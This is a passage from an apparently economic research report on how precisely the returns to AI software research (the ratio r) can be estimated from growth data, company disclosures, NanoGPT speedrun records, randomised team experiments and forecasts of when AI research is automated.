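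- With all the noise switched off and no break, the simple ratio is 1.07 for every length of record. With input growth doubling, the ratio of current growth rates is 0.54 at the break, 0.75 a year later and 0.99 after three years.
- With λ and β both set to zero, efficiency grows at a constant 0.92. After eight years, the standard error of g_A is 0.08 from measurement noise alone, using a fitted line, and 0.18 from progress shocks alone, using the first and last readings.
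- With λ and β restored, the error from progress shocks after eight years falls from 0.18 to roughly 0.07, because leads and setbacks now fade.
- With λ and β at zero, efficiency growth of 1.29 and input growth of exactly 0.86, the ratio is 1.5. If s is 0.53 and there is no measurement noise, the 95% interval after eight years lies wholly above one in about 80% of runs. Lowering efficiency growth to 0.86 and s to 0.35 makes the ratio exactly one, and the share falls to about 2.5%.

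Once the program passes, the most useful experiments are those in which the analyst's model is wrong. One is to generate data with a break and fit the simple ratio anyway. Another is to change the form of the noise. Erdil and colleagues found that the estimates of λ, β and r change substantially depending on whether projects running at the same time share the same noise or each have their own. Generating data under one assumption and fitting a model that makes the other would show how much the mistake reduces coverage.

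Where the record is cut also matters. When Erdil and colleagues hid the last fifth of the chess data, they deliberately kept the 2020 jump in the part they fitted. If the jump had been in the hidden part, the comparison would have depended mainly on which model happened to allow for larger surprises. A simulation with occasional large jumps, cut at random dates, would show how often a real study might have this problem.

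### Sixty-six years of US productivity

Economists have a much longer record for the US economy. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort is rising substantially while research productivity, the growth that each researcher produces, is falling sharply. The 2017 working-paper version measures output as total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. It measures input as spending on research and other intellectual property, divided by the earnings of college-educated men. Since the 1930s this input has risen 23-fold, while growth per unit of input has fallen 41-fold.

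Bloom and colleagues set λ to one rather than estimating it, partly because dividing by wages already gives less weight to less talented researchers, and partly because economists don't agree on λ's value. As a check, they repeated the analysis with λ at 0.75. The yearly fall in research productivity shrank from 5.3% to 4.1%, which implies that β falls from 3.4 to about 2.6. But r, the ratio of λ to β, is about 0.29 either way. Eighty-five years of data pin down r reasonably well, but the separate values of λ and β still depend on the value assumed for λ.

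The published article revised β to 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data for 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so the simple ratio is 0.27. Their full model gives 0.245, which Epoch AI rounds to 0.25. All of these estimates of r are far below one.

The same fit estimates the separate exponents much less precisely, with a λ of 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and a β of 5.42 (standard error 2.51). The correlation between log input and log productivity is 0.974, so by the rule of thumb the 67 yearly readings are worth about three. Eleven years of computer chess data gave a λ of 0.392 with a standard error of only 0.079, because the number of tests followed efficiency far less closely.

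The US estimate of λ is so imprecise that the true value could be zero, which would mean this measure of research has no effect on productivity. If λ were zero, a relationship at least as strong as the estimated one would appear by chance about 13% of the time. λ was negative in six of the hundred resampled fits. When λ and β can both be close to zero, their ratio r can take almost any value, and its standard error across all the fits was 17.4. The much smaller standard error of 0.056 given earlier leaves out the fits with a negative λ.

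Collecting more years of data would be a slow way to establish whether λ is above zero. The estimate is 1.6 standard errors above zero, and 80% power requires 2.8. If the standard error falls with the square root of time, reaching 80% power would take about 200 years of data in total, or until the 2140s.

Erdil and colleagues argue that any measure of research input should at least beat a model in which input has no effect, and they report that often none does. An r of 0.25 for the US economy therefore depends on believing beforehand that research drives productivity. That belief seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that this measure of research is the right one. AI software has the same problem. Staff, computing power, efficiency and spending on data have all been rising together, so a good fit with any one of them would be weak evidence that it caused the progress.

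Estimates of r for computer chips depend heavily on how research input is measured, even though progress was exceptionally steady. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year. In the main estimate by Bloom and colleagues, research input grew by 6.8% a year, which gives an r of about 5. Weighting each firm's research by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors lowers input growth to 4.8% and raises r to about 7. Counting only Intel's research raises input growth to 13.6% and lowers r to 2.6. All three estimates for chips are above one, but the same disagreement about AI software would leave it unclear whether r is above or below one.

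### When r itself changes

So far λ and β have been constants, an assumption that Cunningham and colleagues avoid. They expect the effect of better AI on research to weaken if human labour, computing power or data becomes scarce, but they also report that the effect has been getting stronger recently. A self-sustaining acceleration could therefore begin and later stop.

Suppose that r drifts, with ln r changing each year by a random amount with standard deviation q, and that a single year of data measures ln r with an error of u. If an analyst averages the latest T years to estimate the current value, then

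error variance = u²/T + q²T/3

As the record gets longer, the first term shrinks, but the second grows because the average includes more out-of-date values. The total is smallest when T = √3 × u/q, and adding years beyond that makes the average worse. The table uses u = 0.54, which corresponds to progress shocks of 0.5 a year around a growth rate of 0.92, with research input known exactly. These figures are also illustrative.

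| Typical yearly change in r | Best number of years to average | Smallest log standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 47 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.25 |

Distinguishing an r of 2 from an r of 1 with 80% power requires a log standard error of 0.25, which would be only just achievable with a drift of 10% a year. Distinguishing an r of 1.5 from 1 requires 0.145. With a drift of 5% a year, extra years would never achieve this, because the standard error would not fall below 0.18. Giving recent years more weight would lower that limit only to about 0.16. For an r of 1.07, the drift would have to be less than 0.1% a year.

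Nobody has measured how fast r drifts, but some forecasters expect large changes. Davidson and Houlden's best guess includes a fall from 1.7 to 1.2 by 2030, or about 7% a year if spread evenly over five years. If r falls steadily at that rate, its ten-year average is close to its value five years earlier, about 40% above its current value. An analyst could fit a trend in r instead, but that adds another unknown to a model that already has too many for the data.

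Drift is also easy to confuse with slow adjustment. If laboratories suddenly hire much faster, the measured ratio drops and then recovers, even though r has not changed, whereas it stays down if r has fallen because ideas have really become harder to find. With λ at 0.5, the recovery takes about three years, and the two cases would look much the same for the first year or so.

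## Can better measurement or experiments replace waiting?

Better measurement could achieve more than waiting because it can reduce systematic error, which waiting can't. In the earlier example with four new models a year, eight years of data gave a standard error of 0.28 for efficiency growth, and another eight years lowered it only to 0.24. Halving the systematic error from 0.2 to 0.1 after the first eight years would lower the standard error to 0.22 straight away. Halving the measurement noise instead would lower it only to 0.27, because little of that noise is left after eight years.

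The most valuable new evidence would therefore show what to count as research input and how much research depends on computing power. AI companies already have some of this evidence, and getting the rest would probably require experiments.

### What companies could disclose

Cunningham and colleagues drew up a list of figures that they think companies could feasibly publish. For efficiency growth, which Tadepalli found most worth measuring, they want to know how much computing power went into training each model since 2024. For research input, they want spending on researchers, on computing power for experiments, and on inference, meaning the computing power that runs AI systems when they help with research. They combine the three as

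g_R = S_staff g_staff + S_exp g_exp + S_inf g_inf

Each S is an input's share of research spending, and each g is its growth rate. Spending shares are the right weights if companies minimise costs. A company that got more research from an extra dollar of computing power than from an extra dollar of salary would shift money to computing power until the two were equal. Even if a company misjudges the balance, its spending reflects what its managers believe.

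The shares make no difference when every input grows at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues assume for now that research input and efficiency both triple each year, which makes r equal to one. But inference has recently grown far faster than that. They quote OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose, as an illustration, that inference averaged 5% of research spending over that period and that total research computing power was tripling yearly. Inference then grew at a log rate of 10.3 per year, so

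g_R = 0.95 × 1.10 + 0.05 × 10.3 = 1.56

and r falls from 1 to 0.70. Growth like that can't last, and the simple ratio is unreliable when input suddenly speeds up. Still, an input that makes up a twentieth of spending could move r well below the threshold, and its true share is unknown.

Another way to get g_R is to subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending. This requires a price index, and no existing one fits AI research, because computing power gets cheaper quickly while wages don't. If spending tripled in a year while input prices fell by 15% on average, ignoring the price change would overstate r by about 15%.

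Company disclosure could shorten the wait considerably. With the present error of 0.169 in research input, no amount of efficiency data could reliably show that an r of 1.5 is above one. If disclosure cut that error to 0.05, the test would still take 18 years of data under the fast rule and 52 under the slow rule. An error of 0.05 is also optimistic, because companies' own records can't settle how much outside research to count.

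Accurate training figures for recent models would reduce measurement noise at the end of the trend line. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the computing power used in post-training and for efficiency estimates at several scales. Those would reduce the systematic errors from leaving out post-training and from counting gains that depend on scale.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, consider how hard such figures would be to produce. Personnel departments already have headcounts, which companies could split by team after removing product, marketing and legal staff. Companies could easily calculate computing power as a share of research spending, but they would need a system for classifying its use to divide it among research activities. Efficiency is harder to measure, because a company might have to train extra models that it never puts into production.

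Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the spending and computing figures confidentially, perhaps as industry totals. These would be enough to estimate r if they also covered efficiency. But they would hide differences between companies, and those differences could help separate λ from β.

### What companies have disclosed so far

The companies have mostly published figures on how much their staff use AI. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a July note, METR (2026) showed that converting this figure into research output requires an assumption about the share of researchers' time spent coding. If coding takes half of their time and nothing else speeds up, output rises by a factor of √8, or 2.8. If coding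 takes a quarter, the factor is 1.7.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while a day's work by a junior AI researcher costs $1,200 at METR's figure of $150 an hour. OpenAI's own cost for inference is probably lower than its prices, but inference now looks like too large an input to leave out.

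OpenAI also reports that each experimenter is running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. It notes that its computing power grew a lot over the same period. The report has no series for headcount, total research spending or software efficiency, so nobody can calculate r from it. It counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and its usage figures leave out some of the tools these researchers use.

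A company can show an outside reviewer more than it shows the public. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of the risk report and much other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact what METR wrote, and METR could disclose whether the redactions affected its findings. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

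Under this arrangement, a reviewer with access to the efficiency and spending records could publish r and its standard error without revealing either series. But access doesn't guarantee a clear answer. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

### Comparing companies

Comparing companies that use different mixes of staff and computing power is another way to get more information from the same years. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* does this with 27 yearly observations of four companies, which gave the two conflicting estimates mentioned earlier for the elasticity of substitution, η (eta).

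The method relies on prices. When computing power gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more of it. If companies minimise costs, then

ln(K/L) = constant + η ln(w/p)

where K is research computing power, L is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of computing power. From this equation, Whitfill and Wu obtained the higher estimate of η, 2.58.

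The calculation treats all research computing power as equally useful. Whitfill and Wu also tried assuming that what matters is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. As the models grow, each experiment needs more computing power. With M for the computing power that goes into training those models, the equation becomes

ln(K/L) = constant + η ln(w/p) + (1 − η) ln M

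and the estimate of η falls to −0.10.

A hypothetical example shows how the same behaviour can produce both answers. Suppose the price of computing power halves relative to wages, companies respond by using six times as much of it per employee, and training the largest models comes to require six times as much. If we measure in computing power, companies responded strongly to the lower price, and η is about 2.6. If we measure in experiments, η is zero, because each employee runs as many as before even though an experiment now costs three times as much relative to wages.

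The standard errors of 0.34 and 0.18 measure how much each estimate would vary if its definition were correct. They don't cover the possibility that the definition is wrong, so another decade of data could shrink both errors and leave the two estimates just as far apart. Whitfill and Wu also calculated larger errors, 0.66 and 0.42, that allow for guesswork in the data. The gap between the estimates is still about four times the 0.66 error.

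The paper's data involved a lot of guesswork. The staff counts include people who don't do research, and for many years the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The weakest figure is research computing power. The paper sets it at one third of training computing power for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year and final training runs took 10%, which would make research computing power nine times training computing power instead of one third.

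An error of the same size every year would not affect the estimates, because the constant in the equation would absorb it. But if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The one based on experiments is more at risk, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Published company figures for this ratio in each past year would probably do more to settle the disagreement than several more years of the present data.

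There is some reason to prefer the lower estimate. Accounting for the size of the largest models completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if only total computing power mattered. But the growth of those models explains so much of the variation in the data that this isn't a strong test. A better test would be to observe a company whose largest models stopped growing while computing power kept getting cheaper. Its computing power per employee would keep rising quickly if η were 2.58 and stay flat if η were zero.

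Comparing companies could also reduce the error from progress shocks. If N companies have equally large shocks, and the correlation between any two companies' shocks is c, the variance of their average growth rate is

(s²/T) × [c + (1 − c)/N]

With four companies and no correlation between them, each year of data is worth four years from a single company. With a correlation of 0.5, it is worth only 1.6 years. AI companies read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so the correlation is probably high. This exchange of ideas would also make λ look too small, since a company that hires slowly still benefits from its competitors' discoveries.

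### Small tasks with frequent results

Researchers can measure progress far more often on a small task than on frontier models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. The hardware, test text and target stay the same, so shorter training times come from more efficient software. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records, about one every nine days, and cut the time from 45 minutes to under two.

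Measurement noise is therefore small if someone repeats the timings. The research input is harder to measure. In its July note *Expenditure horizon*, METR (2026) estimated it using interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI system that read the code changes. For one record, the contributor remembered 40 hours of work and the AI system estimated about seven. METR multiplied the AI system's estimates by 1.58 (95% interval 1.07 to 2.62) to match the interviews.

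On these figures, all 82 records took about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000 at $150 an hour. Roughly $50,000 of that effort came before early 2025. Since then, training time has fallen by 57%, so efficiency has doubled 1.2 times, while cumulative effort has doubled 2.3 times. Dividing 1.2 by 2.3 gives an r of about 0.5.

That calculation is only an illustration, and it leaves out the research behind ideas contributors borrowed. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records in an April note and found that ideas imported directly from elsewhere accounted for a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ideas for 3.0-fold and ideas invented for the speedrun for only 1.6-fold. If outside research added another $1 million of input, all before 2025, cumulative input has since risen only from $1.05 million to $1.25 million, and r is about 4.9.

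METR found that as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, each 1% improvement consistently took about 16 hours of work. In the Jones model, a constant amount of work per percentage gain means that β is close to zero, which would make r extremely large. METR doubts that the amount would stay constant over a wider range, and it calls its estimates of hours highly uncertain. So one of the most precisely timed records of AI progress is compatible with an r of 0.5, 5 or far more, depending on how one counts the effort.

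Even efficiency has more than one definition. The April note cites estimates of a 707-fold reduction in training time on fixed hardware and a 75-fold reduction in cost since OpenAI first trained GPT-2 in 2019. Over seven years, these are annual log growth rates of 0.94 and 0.62, so using training time instead of cost makes r about 50% higher.

It is also unclear how much researchers can learn about frontier models from these results. Some ideas carry over to larger models. Speedrun contributors invented Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which was later used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But the speedrun's model has only 124 million parameters, and techniques that help at that size may do nothing for a model a thousand times larger. The speedrun also covers only the initial stage of training, and its public record contains only the ideas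 that worked.

METR used the speedrun mainly to compare people with AI agents. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as human researchers would for the same money. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. METR started six models from a record set in March 2026 and spent up to $10,000 on each. The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the timings. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had horizons of $3,300 and $2,300.

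Those horizons depend heavily on the cost of human progress. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human work instead of $2,500, both fall below $200. If it costs $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. The curve behind the horizon may be more useful for estimating r, because it shows how much extra improvement an agent finds each time its budget doubles. An intelligence explosion depends on the returns to AI systems' research effort, and historical data on human researchers is only a proxy for those returns.

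More records on the same task would barely reduce the error from progress shocks, for the reason Merton gave about share prices. Running a dozen different tasks would help more, as long as a breakthrough in one didn't immediately spread to the others. Different tasks would also give some idea of how much r varies between kinds of AI research.

### Randomised experiments

In past data, staff, computing power and efficiency rise together, and companies may hire more people because research is going well. Assigning research budgets at random would remove both problems. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest experiments to isolate the contribution of better data and to test whether ideas that work in small training runs work in large ones.

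To see how large such an experiment would have to be, suppose that many teams work on similar problems for a few months and that half of them get twice the staff and twice the computing power. Efficiency hardly changes in so short a time, so the Jones model implies that doubling the input multiplies progress by 2^λ. If λ is 0.5, average log output is higher by

0.5 × ln 2 = 0.35

Suppose also that luck and talent give log output a standard deviation of 1 across teams, so that a typical team does better or worse than average by a factor of 2.7. With N teams in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2/N). An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires it to be 2.8 times its standard error, which means

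N = 2 × (2.8/0.35)² ≈ 130

The table applies the same formula to other comparisons. All the figures are illustrations and use the same spread between teams.

| What the experiment should detect | Difference in log output | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of doubling all inputs, if λ = 0.5 | 0.35 | 130 |
| Effect of ten times the inputs, if λ = 0.5 | 1.15 | 12 |
| Effect of doubling staff only, if computing power has a weight of two thirds | 0.12 | 1,200 |
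| Whether computing power has a weight of two thirds or zero, from doubling staff only | 0.23 | 290 |
| Slowdown after efficiency rises 10%, if β = 0.47 | 0.045 | 7,800 |

The experiment requires far fewer teams when their budgets differ more, though a team with ten times the staff may work differently. Recording each team's output beforehand would also allow the analysis to adjust for it, which roughly halves the number of teams needed if past output has a correlation of 0.7 with later output.

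Detecting an effect takes fewer teams than measuring it precisely. With 130 teams per group and a true λ of 0.5, the 95% interval for λ would typically run from 0.15 to 0.85. Measuring λ to within about 10% would take around 1,700 teams per group with doubled budgets, or 150 with tenfold budgets.

The comparison that needs 290 teams may be the most valuable. It would double the staff of some teams while holding their computing power fixed, which would directly test Ho and Whitfill's correction for experimental computing power, at least for the kind of research those teams do.

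### Why β takes longer

An experiment of this kind can estimate λ quickly because λ describes the immediate effect of extra research. β describes how much harder research becomes as discoveries accumulate, so it has almost no effect at first. With β at 0.47, a 10% gain in efficiency slows later progress by only about 4%, which is why the experiment in the last row of the table needs thousands of teams. Doubling efficiency slows later progress by 28%, and about 150 teams per group would be enough to detect that. But even if efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the whole industry takes about 7.6 months to double it, and a single team would probably take far longer.

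An experiment might shorten the wait by starting teams at different points in a technology's history. Some could begin with today's software and others with an older version one tenth as efficient. If ideas get harder to find, the teams with the older version should improve it faster. If β is 0.47, the expected difference is large enough to detect with about 14 teams per group.

Starting from old software is a problem because researchers already know what came next. METR ran into this when it started AI agents from an early NanoGPT record and found that their training data contained later solutions. An experimenter could use AI systems trained only on material that predates the software, but those would be weaker researchers than today's systems.

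Experiments on separate teams also can't fully reveal the λ of a whole field. Two teams that independently find the same improvement both count as successes in the experiment, but the field gains only one improvement. The experiment would therefore tend to overstate how much a larger field speeds up progress.

### Cost and cheaper substitutes

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest randomising labour and computing power across teams, which they acknowledge would be expensive. If a standard team is five people working about 500 hours each over three months, 130 standard teams and 130 double-sized ones would cost about $146 million in salaries alone, at $150 an hour. That is less than a tenth of the $1.7 billion OpenAI budgeted for research computing and salaries in 2024. Recruiting nearly 2,000 qualified researchers and persuading a company to assign their work at random would probably be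 harder than funding the experiment.

Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments would resolve the debate. Testing whether an idea works at the scale of the largest AI models requires enough computing power to train one, which few organisations have. The results could also be misleading if the model used to interpret them is wrong.

Accidental experiments cost nothing to run, but they are seldom clean. In August 2026, OpenAI imposed security restrictions on research with its Astra model. According to OpenAI, computing power for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% over the following week. Erdil and colleagues looked for a sudden cut much like this in chess and couldn't find one. But OpenAI's researchers moved most of the computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. Total research input barely changed, so the episode provides little evidence about λ.

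As one cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues propose using AI systems instead of human teams. An experimenter can run many copies of the same system from the same starting point with different budgets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project that nine AI agents carried out from start to finish for about $18,000 in computing power. At that price, 130 standard projects and 130 with twice the budget would cost $7 million. With METR's budget of $10,000 per NanoGPT run, the total would be about $4 million.

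Experiments with AI teams would also measure the returns to adding more AI researchers, which is closer to what matters for an intelligence explosion. But the results might soon be out of date, because each new generation of models finds ideas that the last one missed. Copies of one model also tend to try similar things. GPT-5.5, for example, produced about 650 variants of the NanoGPT code, mostly by adjusting the same few settings. And 70–90% of the cost of most METR runs went on experiments, so doubling an agent's total budget mainly tests the effect of more computing power. To isolate the effect of adding researchers, the experimenter would have to vary the number of agents and their computing power separately.

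Surveying research managers would be even cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues would ask them how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and twice as much of both. Answers of 12%, 26% and 41% would imply that λ is 0.5, since 1.41 is about 2^0.5, and that computing power has a weight of about two thirds.

Such answers may not be reliable. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey about AI's usefulness provided little evidence about risk. The survey had too few respondents and problems with its question wording, and METR's previous research had found that people's answers to similar questions were poorly calibrated. Surveying more managers would reduce the random error but not a bias they share. Managers also set research budgets based on what they believe produces progress, so the survey might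 largely duplicate the information in the spending shares.

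## Would the answer arrive before AI research is automated?

More years of growth data probably won't pin down r before AI research is automated. Several forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research in 2027 or 2028. Three more years of data would cut the random error in efficiency growth by only 9% to 24%, and studies tend to appear months after their data end. Partial automation is already producing another kind of evidence, but so far it is more informative about the current speed of AI research than about r.

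### Forecasts of different events

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will reach three milestones. An Automated Coder is good enough that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The Superhuman AI Researcher matters most for r, because the loop between better software and more research could then run without people.

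In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress substantially. They gave a 35–65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Their methods for dating the Superhuman AI Researcher give answers from February 2027 to mid-2028. The February 2027 date comes from simulation runs of AI progress that match METR's recent estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, and the mid-2028 date comes from extrapolating people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work. Another method gives a date in 2027 but assumes that a software intelligence explosion will happen, so it can't be evidence that r is above one.

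In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast when a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human help. Clark gave a 60% chance that this will happen by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance for 2027. It could happen before a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives, because a model might manage it while still being a worse researcher than the best people. Clark argues that most AI research is unglamorous engineering, such as enlarging a system, finding out what breaks and fixing it. Clark favoured 2028 over 2027 because, as of May, AI systems had shown little of the creativity that the rest of the work requires, although Clark saw early signs of it in mathematics. If no model can do this by the end of 2028, Clark will conclude that the current approach to AI has some fundamental deficiency. We would then learn something about what AI can do, but little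 about r.

Forecasts of slower progress are mostly older. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 about effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Experts gave a median chance of 20% that its growth would become three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. This is a different event from the automation of AI research, since AI could take over the research without tripling the pace. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, so the balance of opinion in the field could differ.

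Cunningham and colleagues give more recent reasons to expect a delay, but they don't give a date. Data and computing power may run short, and AI systems may soon run out of easy improvements to algorithms. Local opposition is also slowing data centre construction, with at least 20 American projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot within a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared AI progress with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. It found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's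 median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. By November, the group estimated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of that had been less than 4% under the group's most aggressive model.

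These revisions are too large for anyone to plan around a precise date. But automation would have to arrive decades later than forecast, not just two or three years later, for growth data alone to reliably show beforehand that an r of 1.2 is above one.

### What one or three more years would add

Suppose that researchers had a series on software efficiency from the start of 2012 to the end of 2026, or 15 years. As before, the error in its growth rate falls with the square root of time under the slow rule and with time to the power 1.5 under the fast rule. One more year would reduce the error by

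slow rule: 1 − (15/16)^(1/2) = 3%

fast rule: 1 − (15/16)^(3/2) = 9%

Replacing 16 with 18 gives the reduction after three more years, which is 9% under the slow rule and 24% under the fast rule.

The gain for r is smaller, because more efficiency data don't reduce the uncertainty in research input. For example, the 2024 study of language models covered 11 years and had an error of 0.295. Extending that series to the end of 2026 would lower the error to about 0.25 under the slow rule or 0.19 under the fast rule. Adding the input error of 0.169 in quadrature gives a log standard error for r of 0.30 under the slow rule or 0.25 under the fast rule. Extending the series to the end of 2029 would lower these to 0.29 and 0.22. If the true r were 1.5, those three extra years would raise the chance of a 95% interval entirely above one from 27% to 29% under the slow rule, and from 37% to 45% under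 the fast rule.

Publication also takes time. The main efficiency estimate in Tadepalli's calculation uses data up to November 2025, and the paper appeared eleven months later, in late October 2026. At that speed, a study using data to the end of 2027 would come out near the end of 2028. That would be too late for a decision about a Superhuman AI Researcher that arrives in 2027, and only just in time for Clark's forecast.

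Faster publication is possible. METR published its assessment of Anthropic a week after its staff finished eleven weeks of work at the company. But the assessment measured the recent pace of progress and did not estimate r.

### The chance of becoming 90% sure

A decision-maker may not need a 95% interval that lies entirely above or below one, and may already have a view of where r lies. Suppose they start from Tadepalli's estimate, treating ln r as normally distributed with a mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.44. The probability that r is above one is then Φ(0.07/0.44), or 56%. How likely is new evidence to leave them at least 90% sure that r is above one, or at least 90% sure that it is below?

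The answer depends on how much information the new evidence contains. Statisticians measure information as one divided by the variance, so that independent pieces of evidence simply add up. If the new evidence contains k times as much information as everything available so far, the standard deviation of ln r afterwards will be

0.44 / √(1 + k)

Nobody knows beforehand where the new central estimate will be, but we can work out how far it is likely to move. On average, the original variance equals the variance that remains plus the variance of the new central estimate. The new central estimate therefore has a mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of

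0.44 × √(k / (1 + k))

Take new evidence as informative as all that exists, so that k = 1. Both standard deviations are then 0.311. Being 90% sure requires a central estimate at least 1.28 standard deviations from zero, which is 0.399 in either direction. The probabilities are

above one: 1 − Φ((0.399 − 0.07)/0.311) = 14.5%

below one: Φ((−0.399 − 0.07)/0.311) = 6.6%

If researchers doubled what they know about r, this person would have a total chance of about 21% of ending up at least 90% sure.

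With four times as much new evidence as exists today, the remaining standard deviation is 0.197, so the central estimate needs to be only 0.252 from zero for us to be 90% sure whether r is above or below one. The central estimate itself has a standard deviation of 0.394. That gives a 32% chance of becoming 90% sure that r is above one and a 21% chance of becoming 90% sure that it is below one, or 53% in total.

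We can also express extra years as values of k. Under the slow rule, information grows in proportion to T, so three more years add 3/15, or 20%. Under the fast rule, it grows as T³, so the same three years add (18/15)³ − 1, or 73%. The table shows the results of this illustrative calculation.

| Extra years after 2026 | Reduction in error, slow rule | Reduction in error, fast rule | Chance of becoming 90% sure, slow rule | Chance of becoming 90% sure, fast rule |
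|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9% | Under 0.1% | 1% |
| 3 | 9% | 24% | 0.7% | 14% |
| 10 | 23% | 54% | 13% | 51% |

Doubling the information would take 15 more years under the slow rule and about four under the fast rule. Both estimates are optimistic because they treat all of the 0.44 as random error. Part of it comes from disagreement about what to measure, which more years of data would not resolve.

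The starting point matters too. Someone who accepts Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, and its published range, is already about 97% sure that r is above one. Someone who also accepts their correction for experimental computing power divides the estimate by three and is about 92% sure that the corrected figure is below one. These two people have the same data but disagree about how research uses computing power, so a larger set of growth rates could make both more confident without reducing their disagreement.

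### Learning from early automation

AI systems already do part of the research, so perhaps nobody has to rely on data about human researchers. The most detailed evidence is METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is now improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined measure of test results, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

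METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On a log scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, the same figure Lifland and colleagues use.

A speed-up like this does not show that r is above one, because r depends on both λ and β, and the speed-up reflects λ but not yet β. A 1.7-fold speed-up means that AI has raised effective research input 1.7-fold if λ is 1, or 2.9-fold if λ is 0.5. In both cases, r could be 0.5 or 2.

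The difference between those two values of r would show up only later, if hardware and human staff stopped growing while AI did nearly all the research. But companies keep adding computing power, which also raises scores on the index. Dividing efficiency growth by input growth does not help in the meantime, because a sudden rise in research input distorts that ratio for several years.

In an online debate in January 2026 about how much evidence of this kind could show, the hopeful side expected some evidence within a year and a fairly decisive answer by 2030. It argued that as AI takes over more research, outsiders could see whether software progress speeds up, whether it needs much computing power, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. It conceded that evidence on this last question would be weak before an explosion began, because today's progress is a poor guide to the difficulty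 of ideas that nobody has yet tried to find. It also worried that competing companies would keep the best evidence private.

The sceptical reply was that data on human research may miss whatever would drive an explosion. AI systems might be able to expand some mental ability that people can hardly expand at all. For example, they might learn far more from each experiment, or develop in months a body of theory that would take people a thousand years. Data on past research could not reveal the returns to such an ability, because people have always had about the same amount of it.

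The hopeful side answered that the first AI researchers will probably work much like a very large human workforce, especially while people manage them. If the returns to that kind of work are too low, an explosion is less likely to start. The sceptics accepted that low returns would reduce the probability, but only gradually, because if one generation of AI fails to set off an explosion, the next might still succeed.

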